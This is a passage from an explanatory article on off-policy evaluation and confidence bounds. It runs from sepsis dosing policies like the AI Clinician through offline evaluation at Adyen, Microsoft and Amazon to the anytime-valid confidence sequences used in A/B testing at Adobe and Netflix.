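The study then compared models of doctors' decisions on real sepsis records. The true probabilities were unknown, so the treatments given to similar patients in held-out data served as the standard. A neural network put about 21% of its probability on the wrong actions for the least ill patients and 43% for the most ill. The figures were 13% and 20% for a simpler method that looks up the most similar patients in the training data. The comparison probably favoured the simpler method, because the standard also relied on similar patients.

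A second test avoided this bias. The researchers split the patients into two groups and treated one group's doctors as the "new policy", so its true results were known. Estimates based on similar patients had a mean squared error of 2.5, compared with 4.0 for the neural network. When the researchers added a model of patient outcomes to the estimator, the choice between these two methods made little difference, because most of the error came from the outcome model.

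Researchers usually calculate confidence bounds as if their estimates of the doctors' decision probabilities were exact. The AI Clinician's 66.4% result suggests how much this assumption can matter, since only the model of the doctors' decisions changed between those runs.

### Causes that the records leave out

Even perfect estimates of how doctors treat patients with given recorded measurements are not enough for a valid bound if doctors also use unrecorded information. Off-policy methods normally assume that no such information affects both the treatment and the outcome. Taufiq (2024) explains in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that in medicine, this assumption means the data contain everything clinicians use to make treatment decisions.

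Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 of them look worse to the doctor at the bedside. Of these, 40% will die whatever the dose, compared with 10% of the others. The doctor gives a high dose to 40 of the 50 who look worse and to 10 of the others. Of the 50 patients on a low dose, 8 die (16%), and of the 50 on a high dose, 17 die (34%). An analyst would conclude that giving everyone a low dose would reduce the death rate from 25% to 16%, even though the dose makes no difference. With a million such patients, a 95% bound on the death rate under a low dose would be very close to 16%, while the true rate would be 25%.

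Intensive care records have this problem. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often stop vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, not because the patient has improved. The records do not label this change of goal. Across the studies it cites, the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%, so the size of the problem could differ greatly between hospitals.

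The AI Clinician's developers knew about this and tried to remove such patients. They excluded anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them at the end of the data collection period, and died within 24 hours. But the rule would also remove patients who died after their doctors mistakenly stopped the drug too early, and a dosing policy should learn from such deaths.

### The cost of allowing for hidden causes

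Researchers can compute bounds that remain valid if hidden causes exist, but these bounds are wider. One common approach sets a limit, Λ, on how much unrecorded information can multiply or divide the odds that a doctor chooses a treatment. When Λ is 1, unrecorded information has no effect on those odds. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) develops a method that uses such a limit for sequences of decisions, and applies it to sepsis records to show how sensitive learned policies are to hidden causes.

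In the example with 100 patients, half got the low dose, so the odds were even. If Λ is 4, a patient's real chance of a low dose could have been anywhere from 20% to 80%, so each low-dose patient may stand for between 1.25 and 5 patients. Eight low-dose patients died, so a policy of low doses for everyone could result in anywhere from 10 deaths per 100 patients (8 × 1.25) to 40 (8 × 5).

| Limit on hidden causes (Λ) | Possible death rate if everyone gets a low dose |
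|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 16% |
| 2 | 12% to 24% |
| 4 | 10% to 40% |
| No limit | 8% to 58% |

The true rate is 25%. The range for Λ = 2 excludes it because the doctor's unrecorded impression changed the odds by a factor of 4. Nobody can estimate this factor from the data, so someone with clinical knowledge has to choose Λ. More patients would not narrow the ranges, because the ranges are calculated as if the death rates were known exactly.

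The ranges also widen with each additional treatment decision. Taufiq develops bounds for sequences of decisions, and these bounds hold under any amount of hidden confounding. Without a limit on confounding, records can generally show a policy's outcome only for patients whose whole treatment matched the policy. If 25 of 3,855 patients match, the possible death rate spans more than 99 percentage points, which makes the bound nearly useless as evidence for the policy. Taufiq instead uses such bounds to test computer simulations of patients. A wide range can still be useful there, because a simulation whose predictions fall outside it must be wrong.

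### The choice of states and rewards

A bound also holds only for the chosen definitions of states and rewards. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Each policy could have its own bound, but a doctor couldn't tell from the bound which of the conflicting recommendations to follow.

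Long time steps can hide the reason for a treatment. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor gives vasopressors, and the pressure recovers, all within one four-hour step, the record may show the drug alongside a normal blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues warned that an algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. The developers agreed that four hours was "quite coarse" and described it as a compromise with the available data.

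Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran over 17,000 evaluations on the sepsis data with different algorithms, rewards and evaluation methods. The rankings varied greatly, and in some cases policies that chose treatments at random scored higher than learned ones. The published studies they reviewed used several evaluation methods and rewards, so even with an exact bound, a team could, even unintentionally, settle on a combination that favours its own policy.

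Clinicians can catch some of these errors by reading individual cases. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated patients with the real hospital stays they were based on. The model predicted that some patients would be discharged while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. It also tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients in its data had received them. This check provides no confidence level, but it revealed faults that a value estimate had missed.

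### From records to patients

The developers of the AI Clinician called for clinical trials in their 2018 article, and in their 2019 paper they described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses.

Later studies have tested how doctors respond to the AI Clinician's advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because the system's suggested doses resembled what doctors had given and others because they didn't. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined how intensive care clinicians react to recommendations based on the same system. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experts rated every combination of doses for a set of cases. The researchers then compared how often physicians chose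 the best combination with how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

These experiments measure decisions, not survival, but they reveal another gap in the original bounds. Doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so patients are treated under a joint policy of the AI and the doctor, as Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. A bound on the AI policy alone doesn't apply to this joint policy, and hospital records from before the system existed can't show how doctors would respond to its recommendations.

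Only a trial with patients can measure the joint policy. If the AI Clinician reduced hospital deaths from 16.4% to 8%, a randomised trial with about 235 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a more believable reduction of two percentage points would take about 5,100 per group. Before either trial, a hospital could check that the system works on live data by running it without acting on its advice.

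No randomised trial of the AI Clinician seems to have been published. According to Zhao's review, healthcare reinforcement learning has produced many policies but little evidence from real use, with too few prospective studies to combine their results. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, also finds a lack of studies showing that AI models improve outcomes when hospitals use them.

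## Estimates and experiments in payments and recommendations

A hospital can't easily test a new dosing policy, but a payment company or a website can quickly test a new policy on a small share of its customers. These companies could also compute a performance bound from their logs beforehand. Their published accounts show how much they rely on logged data when they can also run a live test.

### Choosing what to test at Adyen

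Adyen processes payments for other businesses. Its software can adjust a payment request, for example by changing some of the accompanying data, to make the customer's bank more likely to approve it. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) describes how the company evaluates new versions of this software. Adyen had relied mainly on A/B tests, but 58% of them were flat or inconclusive, which wasted more than 20 weeks of testing time a year.

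Egg tested four ways of estimating a version's performance from logs by comparing the estimates with the results of A/B tests run over a year. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates and live results rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

| Estimator | How it works | Weekly correlation with live results |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | averages the weighted outcomes | above 0.8 |
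| Normalised weights | divides the weighted outcomes by the sum of the weights | above 0.8 |
| Outcome model | predicts the result of each action the new version would take | negative |
| Model plus weights | uses weights to correct the model's errors | near zero |

Egg had expected simple weighting to do worst, because the new versions behaved very differently from the logged choices and the weights were large. But the variance of its estimates mostly disappeared at around one million transactions, and Adyen has billions. Each payment also involves only one decision, so the weights don't multiply as they did over 20 visits to a website.

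Versions with higher estimates from the outcome model tended to do worse in live tests, hence the negative correlation. Egg suspects that the model misrepresented how payments succeed or fail. Lee et al. also based their main sepsis estimates on a model of future outcomes. A hospital that never runs a live trial has no comparable way to discover such a failure.

Adyen uses its estimates to decide which versions to A/B test, not which to release. If an estimate is too high, the A/B test will reveal the mistake, but if it is too low, the company may discard a good version and never find out. Egg projects that finding good versions sooner will recover between 9 and 54 million transactions over six months.

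### Probabilities from exploration traffic

Most commercial systems always take the action with the highest score, so analysts can't use importance weights to evaluate a different policy from their logs. On the podcast Recsperts, Bram van den Akker, a machine-learning scientist at Booking.com, recalls that teams often offer their model's scores as the action probabilities that those weights require. But a score of 0.9 means that a payment would probably succeed with a given action, not that the system takes that action 90% of the time.

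Adyen's logs also lacked the probabilities, but its software chose actions at random for some payments to keep learning, a practice called exploration. For those payments, the probabilities are known from the software's design. If it picks one of ten possible actions at random, each has a probability of 10%.

Suppose a company has a million exploration payments of this kind, and banks would approve 90% of payments under a new version that always picks one particular action for each payment. About 100,000 of the million will have received the action the new version would have chosen. An analyst can drop the weights and compute a bound from those records alone, as in the earlier website example with offers A and B.

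| Method | Kind | Margin at 95% confidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding on the weighted outcomes | exact | 1.2 |
| Normal curve on the weighted outcomes | approximate | 0.47 |
| Clopper–Pearson on the matching payments | exact | 0.16 |
| Clopper–Pearson on a million live payments | exact | 0.05 |

This shortcut works only if every payment has the same number of possible actions. When it works, looseness is again a poor reason to omit the bound.

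### Correlation and coverage

Egg's results show that the estimates are useful for ranking versions, but not that a bound computed from them would hold. If every estimate were exactly one percentage point too high, the correlation with the true values would be perfect, yet a lower bound 0.16 points below each estimate would be wrong every time. To check a 95% bound, Adyen would have to count how often the live result satisfied it, allowing for random error in that result. A year of A/B tests should provide the data for this, but Egg reports no such count.

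If estimates and results follow normal curves, a correlation of 0.8 means that the estimates rank about four out of five pairs of versions correctly. Some of that correlation could come from differences between the tests. For instance, if one test covered a country where banks approve more payments, both the estimate and the live result would be higher, regardless of how good the version was.

An estimator can become more accurate while its bounds get worse. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies systems like those at Amazon, where the researchers work. One program narrows a huge catalogue to a short list, and another picks from it. A new version of the first program may list products that the old one never did. The logs contain no results for those products, so ordinary weighting counts their value as zero.

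Wang and colleagues grouped similar products and used the old ones to represent the new ones. They tested this on public data from a fashion website, hiding 40 of its 80 products from the log. The average squared error was less than a third of that of a standard method that combines a model with weights.

However, 93% of the remaining error was bias, which more data doesn't remove. The bias was about 3.7 times the standard deviation of the estimates, so a 95% interval based on that standard deviation would contain the true value only about 5% of the time. The standard method is less accurate, but its interval would contain the true value about 87% of the time. The new method is better for choosing what to test, but it doesn't provide a valid bound without a limit on the bias.

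### Microsoft's Decision Service and Personalizer

Microsoft built intervals from logged data into a product. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe its Decision Service, which randomises some of its choices, records their probabilities and learns from the results. It can evaluate many policies from one log. For K policies at once, the width of the confidence interval is roughly

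$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{\varepsilon N}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}}$$

where N is the number of records, ε is the smallest probability that any action had, and C is a small constant. Because K is inside a logarithm, covering a billion policies instead of one takes only about eight times as much data at δ = 0.05. The interval holds for all K policies together, so an analyst may look at every result and pick the best policy without raising the risk of error above δ.

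Microsoft's news site, MSN, used the service to order its articles and randomised 33% of its decisions, but still ran A/B tests before making the service its default. Over two weeks, one prominent block got more than 25% more clicks than it did with the editors' ordering, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. The service could also show live estimates for alternative policies. Several customers planned to install alerts based on these estimates, but none had done so in production when the paper appeared.

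According to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the pilot became a commercial product called Personalizer. Customers could use it to evaluate policies on past data. The product's technical reference, *Personalizer Client v1.1-preview.1*, lists an average reward and a "Gaussian confidence interval" among the results. The interval is approximate because it assumes a normal distribution. In its guidance, Microsoft warned that the estimates were "computed instead of measured" and that users should pay attention to the confidence band around the baseline, which is the performance of the customer's existing default.

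A normal-curve interval can mislead most when it is used for the baseline. Suppose a site has ten options and randomises 30% of its choices, so an option that the model doesn't favour has a 3% chance of appearing. If the old default is never the favourite and gets clicked 5% of the times it is shown, 1,000 records will contain an average of 1.5 clicks on it. More than one in five logs of that size will contain none. The baseline estimate is then zero with an interval of zero width, and almost any new policy will seem certain to be better.

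Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer set-ups in September 2023, scheduled the service's retirement for 1 October 2026, and recommended an open-source replacement. Microsoft gave no reason in its announcement, so the retirement is weak evidence about whether customers valued the intervals.

### What exploration and logging cost

Some users have to receive the random actions, and some of those actions will be worse than what the system would normally have done. Van den Akker suggests starting with 2 to 5% of users, and says he prefers the word "stochasticity" because product managers dislike "randomisation" so much. Microsoft's guidance gives the example of starting at 30% and falling to 10%. Wang and colleagues note that companies often randomise in a separate policy that serves only a minority of users.

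If a random action lowered the approval rate by one percentage point in the hypothetical payment log, a million exploration payments would result in 10,000 fewer approvals. A live test could measure one version equally precisely with 100,000 payments, so the log needs less traffic than live tests only when a company uses it to evaluate more than ten versions. It would greatly benefit a company with hundreds of ideas, but live tests would be better for three or four.

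The system also has to record the available actions, the action it took, the probability of taking it, the information it had about the customer, and the outcome. *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, a blog post about Microsoft's system, mentions "stupid-but-killer bugs" in this recording. Agarwal and colleagues simulated several such bugs on MSN's data. With a correct log, estimates of a policy's performance on training data and on later test data agreed within 5%. When they overrode 10% of the logged actions, as editors sometimes do, but kept the original probabilities, the two estimates differed by a factor of 3. If an editor pins an article that the software would have shown 1% of the time, each click on it counts as 100 clicks.

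Companies that didn't record the probabilities can try to estimate them, as hospital researchers do. Sohoney, Prabhu and Chaoji, in *Handling Confounding for Realistic Off-Policy Evaluation*, tried this on Amazon's payment page, using records in which customers had chosen their own payment method. With three groups of facts about each order, the estimated success rate of a recommendation policy was within 0.8% of the true one. Without one group the estimate was 31% too high, and without two it was 105% too high. Yet the model of customers' choices fitted new data almost equally well in all three cases, with an error score between 1.301 and 1.312. A team that judged its probabilities by that score could easily fail to notice that its estimated success rate was wrong.

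The same researchers estimated purchase rates for four versions of Amazon's product search. When they accounted for both the query and the product category, the estimates predicted the winner in all three A/B tests available for comparison. Without the category, the estimates predicted the wrong winner in one of the three.

Delay is another obstacle. MSN waited ten minutes for each click before using a record, but van den Akker points out that Booking.com may hear from a traveller months after a recommendation. Conditions also change after the data are logged. A policy trained on one day of MSN data received 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on that day's data, and 46% as many the day after. MSN replaced its model every five minutes, so a bound on any one model would have been out of date almost as soon as an analyst computed it.

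### Why recommender teams guess and check

David Rohde, a researcher at the advertising company Criteo, argues in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice* (2024) that teams seldom estimate a new recommender's performance before testing it. He says they optimise a proxy, such as how often people choose two products together, then run an A/B test to see whether clicks or sales improve. If they don't, the team tries another proxy. He calls this "shooting in the dark" because teams can't tell in advance which proxy is better.

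Rohde considers A/B tests the gold standard and has little faith in importance weights. He objects that the weights' variance is very high and that the usual remedies favour policies close to the old one. He also thinks published experiments make weighting look good by using few actions with enormous differences between them.

Adyen's results seem to contradict him, but the number of actions may explain much of the disagreement. If a system chooses at random among ten actions a million times, about 100,000 of its choices will match a new policy's. If it chooses among 10,000 products instead, only about 100 will match, and at a click rate of 1% those would produce about one click, which is too few for any inequality to give a useful bound.

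Rohde would rather build better models of how users respond, although the outcome model was the least successful method at Adyen. He blames such failures on the shortcuts in standard modelling tools and proposes Bayesian models that use more of the available information. He may be right, but a bound on the outcome would then depend on the model's assumptions, as the value-at-risk bounds for robots did.

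Rohde is more optimistic about hidden causes than the hospital researchers are. Software can act only on recorded data, so a company that keeps all the data its software used should have a record of every reason behind the software's choices. He adds that poor engineering often creates hidden causes anyway, for instance when separate teams build parts of a system with different information. Amazon's payment records had another source of hidden causes, because customers made the choices instead of software.

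### The price of a cheap mistake

Van den Akker observes that most A/B tests aren't very expensive, since both versions are usually reasonable and a company can stop a bad one early. This greatly reduces the value of a guarantee before the test. Suppose the payment company handles 10 million payments a day and tries new versions on 1% of them. A harmful version that lowers the approval rate by 0.3 percentage points would lose 300 payments a day during the test. A good version that raises the rate by 0.1 points would gain 10,000 a day in full use. Discarding the good version would therefore lose about as many payments each day as testing the harmful one would in a month.

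A strict lower bound is badly suited to these costs. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the log of a million exploration payments, assuming the company already knows its current approval rate precisely.

| Test a version live if this is above the current rate | Good versions lost (gain of 0.1 points) | Useless versions tested (no gain) | Harmful versions tested (loss of 0.3 points) |
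|---|---|---|---|
| 95% lower bound | 72% | 5% | almost none |
| Estimate | 15% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 95% upper bound | 0.3% | 95% | 6% |

Requiring the lower bound to pass would reject nearly three quarters of the good versions to prevent mistakes that a live test catches cheaply. Adyen instead ranks versions by their estimates, which makes more sense. Van den Akker likewise recommends using logged data to choose candidates, but never to replace the A/B test. Wang and colleagues describe offline evaluation as a way to justify running an A/B test.

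Companies still arguably underuse these bounds. A company could use an upper bound to reject most harmful versions while keeping nearly every good one. The bound could also show that a version can't improve results enough to be worth testing, which would be useful to a company where 58% of tests lead nowhere. *Off-Policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), from Microsoft Research, provides bounds for logged one-step decisions that hold at any sample size and whenever the analyst chooses to stop. A company that already explores and records its probabilities could add such a bound to an estimate with little extra work.

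Even a good bound from logs would seldom determine whether a company releases a new version. An A/B test measures that version under current conditions and requires no importance weights. Analysts can also compute a bound from the test's results. Once a company has decided to run the test, a guarantee from older data adds little.

### When a live test is slow or harmful

Logged data are more useful when outcomes take months to observe. If Booking.com ran a new test, it would have to wait for travellers to cancel or complete their stays. A log from last year already contains cancellations and completed stays, so the company could use it to evaluate a policy today, though travellers' habits may have changed since then.

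The best conditions for computing a bound from logs tend to occur where the bound is least needed, because collecting suitable logs means choosing some actions at random, which is itself an experiment on customers. A payment company that may do this can usually run an A/B test too. A bound computed beforehand would be far more valuable where a live test could seriously hurt someone, but the data are harder to get there, since a hospital that may not test a new policy on patients generally can't give them random doses either.

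A few settings avoid this problem. People may accept random choices among options that experts already consider reasonable, as in the simulated insulin study, where the settings came from a range a doctor might have proposed. In other settings, records from the old policy show what the alternatives would have done. Microsoft's cloud service always waited ten minutes for an unresponsive machine before moving its work elsewhere, so its records showed whether the machine would have recovered after any shorter wait. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from those records that a learned policy would cut wasted time by 19%, and they considered this enough to proceed to production. They gave no confidence bound, although they could have computed one from the records without importance weights.

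## Bounds that stay valid during an A/B test

An A/B test provides data for a bound on the new version's performance, but teams usually check the results before the planned end and stop when one version seems clearly ahead. This breaks the guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval, which is valid for a single look at a sample size chosen in advance. Several companies now offer or use bounds that remain valid however often anyone looks, and these are among the clearest examples of high-confidence bounds in routine commercial use.

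### False alarms from repeated checks

Suppose a website tests two identical versions of a page. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a difference. If the team checks at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to 19%, according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. It would be 40% with ten separate experiments, but is lower here because each check reuses the data from earlier checks. The chance is 37% with 100 checks and 53% with 1,000, and a team that checks indefinitely is certain to declare a difference eventually.

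Medical statisticians dealt with this problem decades ago. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a two-page note that gave doctors a table of stricter thresholds. In a trial with ten planned looks at the data, a result must be significant at the 1.07% level at any one look, which keeps the overall false-positive risk at 5%.

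Planned looks suit a clinical trial, but they are harder to enforce on a website, where many people can open the dashboard at any time. They can still work in a company, and the music service Spotify uses a method of this type. Its *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* says the choice of method should depend on whether data arrive in batches and whether a team can estimate the largest sample it will reach. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) instead uses intervals that stay valid whenever the experimenter decides to stop.

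### How a confidence sequence works

A confidence sequence gives an interval for each sample size, with the stated confidence that all of the intervals contain the true value. If many teams each ran a 95% confidence sequence, at most 5% of them would ever see an interval that missed the true value. With ordinary 95% intervals, 5% of the teams would have an interval that missed at any given moment, but which teams those were would change over time, and eventually every team would have seen a miss.

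The guarantee comes from an argument about betting. Suppose someone claims that a page's purchase rate is 10%. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets on each visitor at odds that are fair if the claim is true. One such bet would multiply her money by 1.2 when a visitor buys and by about 0.978 when a visitor doesn't. At a purchase rate of 10%, she neither gains nor loses on average, because 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.978 is 1, apart from rounding.

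The chance that her money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, she could plan to quit at $20 and expect to leave with more than the $1 she started with, which is impossible in a fair game. So if she does reach $20, either the claim is false or something with at most a 5% chance has happened. This limit applies to the whole game, so she can check her money after every visitor.

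If the true rate is 12%, her money will typically reach $20 after about 1,400 visitors. But that bet was designed for a rate of 12%, and she doesn't know the true rate, so she splits her dollar among many bets, each suited to a different rate. A mixture of fair bets is also fair, so the 1-in-20 limit still holds.

To get an interval, the sceptic plays a separate game against every possible rate. At any point in the test, the interval contains the rates against which she has less than $20. She has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 against the true rate, so the true rate stays inside the interval for the whole test with at least 95% probability.

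If the sizes of the bets follow a bell curve, the mixture leads to a short formula. Adobe's *Confidence Sequences, p-values, and Confidence* gives it for the average result of one version:

$$\hat\mu \pm \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(n\rho^2+1)}{n^2\rho^2}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{n\rho^2+1}}{\delta}}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average of n results, $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and ρ sets the spread of the bets. The analyst must fix ρ in advance, and Adobe uses ρ² = 0.001585 for its customers.

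Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 visitors buy something. The average is 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.30, and nρ² is 15.85. At δ = 0.05 the margin is

$$0.30\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 16.85}{158{,}500}\,\ln\frac{4.105}{0.05}} \approx 0.0092$$

The interval runs from 9.1% to 10.9%. An ordinary 95% interval from the same data would run from 9.4% to 10.6%.

| Visitors | Ordinary margin, in percentage points | Confidence sequence margin | Ratio |
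|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 | 20.1 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 1.9 |

At 100 visitors, the lower limit is below zero, so it rules nothing out. For larger tests, the confidence sequence is less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval. The confidence sequence would need about 26,000 visitors to match the ordinary interval's margin at 10,000. A team that could commit to looking at the results ten times could instead use an ordinary interval with a stricter threshold, which would make it only about 1.3 times as wide.

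Adobe's formula is approximate, but *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives exact versions. Their width also shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, apart from a slowly growing factor.

### Adobe's testing products

Adobe now computes confidence sequences in two products, Journey Optimizer and Customer Journey Analytics. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) explain that they chose approximate sequences because exact ones are usually wider and take a different form for each type of problem. The approximate formula needs only the number of users, the sum of their results and the sum of the squared results, so it takes little computation at any scale.

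The main bound is an interval that covers the difference between two versions' average results, such as purchase rates, at 95% confidence. When the interval no longer includes zero, Journey Optimizer labels the test "Conclusive" and puts a star beside the best version. According to Adobe's *Understand statistical calculations*, the software corrects for the number of comparisons when a test has more than two versions. The customer still decides what to do, because the label doesn't trigger a release.

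Maharaj and colleagues compared the confidence sequence with a continuously monitored ordinary test on 2,089 real experiments. The ordinary test found a significant difference in 901 of them, and the confidence sequence found one in only 593 of those. They treat the other 308 as errors of the ordinary test, but nobody knows the true differences in real experiments. Some of the 308 were probably real effects that the confidence sequence, with its wider interval, would have confirmed with more data. Their simulations are better evidence because the versions being compared were identical, so any difference found was a false alarm. Across 10,000 simulated tests, the confidence sequence kept the false alarm rate below 5%, while the monitored ordinary test's rate kept rising as the tests went on.

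Maharaj and colleagues found that their method needs two to three times the sample of an ordinary test with the same chance of detecting an effect. Amplitude, another company with a testing product, tells customers in its documentation, *Sequential testing for statistical inference*, that they will need far fewer observations on average than with a t-test. Both can be true because an ordinary test has to fix its sample size in advance from a guess about the effect. If the effect is twice as large as the guess, a quarter of that sample would be enough, so a confidence sequence would usually stop first, even if it needs two to three times that minimum. If the guess was right, the ordinary test finishes sooner.

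In an Adobe forum thread, *Does the Target Sample Size Calculator apply to CJA reporting?*, a user asked why Customer Journey Analytics took much longer than Adobe Target to report on the same pages. An Adobe employee replied in January 2026 that Target uses a classical t-test. Target is the product closest to Adobe's 2015 research on off-policy bounds, yet it still uses the older method, so the newer bounds have not replaced that method everywhere even within one company.

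### Netflix's release checks

Netflix uses confidence sequences to catch faulty versions of its app. Before a full release, it gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares them with a group using the existing version, a practice called canary testing. Developers used to run ordinary statistical tests repeatedly during these trials, and the resulting false alarms led them to look for faults that didn't exist.

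*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the replacement. One of its main measures is play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the video. The average delay can stay the same while a few users wait much longer, so the method bounds the whole distribution. For every possible delay, it compares the versions by the share of videos that start within that time. The bounds have 99% confidence and are exact for independent measurements.

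If the bounds show that the new version is worse at any point in the distribution, the system alerts the developers. In one trial this took about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds, and Netflix stopped the release. In another trial, a bug prevented some videos from playing, and the system detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the old tests would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases.

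A trial can also end with a pass, once there is 99% confidence that the two distributions differ by less than a tolerance the developer sets. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a pass would take at least 14,500 video starts in each version, which a service of Netflix's size can collect quickly. The bound is therefore part of the release decision, much like the safety test in a Seldonian algorithm, although Netflix applies it to ordinary software and not specifically to machine-learning models.

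For counts such as successful starts, the guarantee also assumes that events arrive at a steady rate. That is reasonable over 11 seconds but not for a rarely used device, where a trial may last until evening viewing changes the rate. Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* gives a test for rates that change over time.

### Off-policy bounds on a running system

The same idea works with importance weights. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provides exact confidence sequences for a new policy's performance, computed from the records of a system that is still running and learning. An analyst can watch the lower bound and switch to the new policy as soon as the bound exceeds the old policy's performance. The paper calls this "gated deployment".

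The website in the earlier example showed offer B to 10% of its visitors and averaged 0.42 purchases per visitor, while always showing B would average 0.60. If the estimate for always showing B stayed at 0.60, the lower limit from Adobe's approximate formula would exceed 0.42 after about 1,700 visitors. The lower limit of an ordinary 95% interval would exceed 0.42 after about 670, but a team could rely on that interval only if it had chosen that sample size in advance.

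Like the empirical Bernstein inequality, the method accounts for how much the weighted results vary, but it doesn't require a limit on the largest weight. This helps on a running system, because the analyst may not know in advance how its action probabilities will change as it learns.

As with other bounds based on importance weights, the system must choose its actions at random with known probabilities. Users' behaviour may drift over time, but earlier actions must not change how later users respond.

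It is unclear whether any company runs this in production. Waudby-Smith and colleagues offer gated deployment as a motivating example, not a description of a live system. Three of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, but the documentation for Microsoft's Personalizer listed an ordinary normal-curve interval.

### Why these bounds caught on

An A/B test avoids most of the problems that make bounds from logged data loose. When software assigns users to two versions by a fair coin flip, every record has a weight of 2, so a few users cannot dominate the estimate. Each user gets one assignment, so there are no weights to multiply together. Maharaj and colleagues note that companies often fail to record the assignment probabilities, and Adobe substitutes the share of users who received each version. This works because the assignment does not depend on the user, whereas a doctor's choice of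 dose depends on how ill the patient looks.

The extra width is less of a problem when large samples are easy to collect. A hospital that needed 2.5 times as many patients might have to wait years, but a busy website may need only a few more days.

The software also does the statistics, so an Adobe customer sees the interval without asking for it or knowing how it works. The history of clinical trials suggests that this automation matters a great deal. McPherson's table was simple enough for any doctor to use in 1974, but Gluud and Thorlund report that such corrections became normal practice only after good software existed and American and European regulators had endorsed planned interim looks at the data in 1998. Netflix and Adobe adopted confidence sequences without a regulator requiring it, because their own users kept checking results early and false alarms were wasting developers' time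 and making them distrust the tests.

### When one group affects the other

A confidence sequence bounds the difference between the two groups during the test. When the groups affect each other, this difference can be far from the effect of giving everyone the new version, which is what a company wants to know.

Netflix saw this when it tested the cap on video bitrate (the amount of data per second of video) that it had introduced during the pandemic to relieve crowded networks. In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) used two similar, congested links to one internet provider, capping 95% of the traffic on one and 5% on the other. Within each link, capped traffic had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped traffic, so either A/B test alone suggested that capping reduced throughput. But capped traffic on the mostly capped link had 12% higher throughput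 than uncapped traffic on the mostly uncapped link.

Capping had freed space on the network, which also benefited uncapped users on the same link. The experiment included about 14 million video sessions, so the error did not come from a small sample. A confidence sequence on either A/B test would have narrowed around the wrong answer as more data came in.

Switching a whole network back and forth between versions reduces this bias, but changes in demand over time can then affect the comparison. Spang and colleagues point out that a completely unbiased measurement would require putting all traffic on the new version, which nobody would do before testing it.

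### Outcomes that come later

A test also doesn't measure what happens after it ends. Adobe's *Get started with content experiments* says the software credits a purchase to a version only if the user buys within seven days of being assigned to it. If a discount led 100 people to buy this week instead of next month, the test would count 100 extra purchases, although the company would have gained none.

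Measuring each user for longer can create a different error. Suppose the measure is a user's total listening time since joining the test. That total keeps changing between checks, so in the betting argument, bets that the sceptic had already settled would reopen. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* reports that standard sequential tests can raise too many false alarms with such measures.

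### Recommenders that share training data

Recommendation systems often keep learning during a test, and companies usually train both versions on data from all users, so each version learns from the other's recommendations. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) simulated five learning methods that recommended 11 items over 2 million rounds. When the methods shared data, those that always picked the item that looked best did very well, because other methods had tried the unpopular items. When each method learned only from its own data, a method that explores came first, and another rose from last place to second. A company that trusted the shared-data test could release a method that performs worse once it no longer has data from other methods' exploration.

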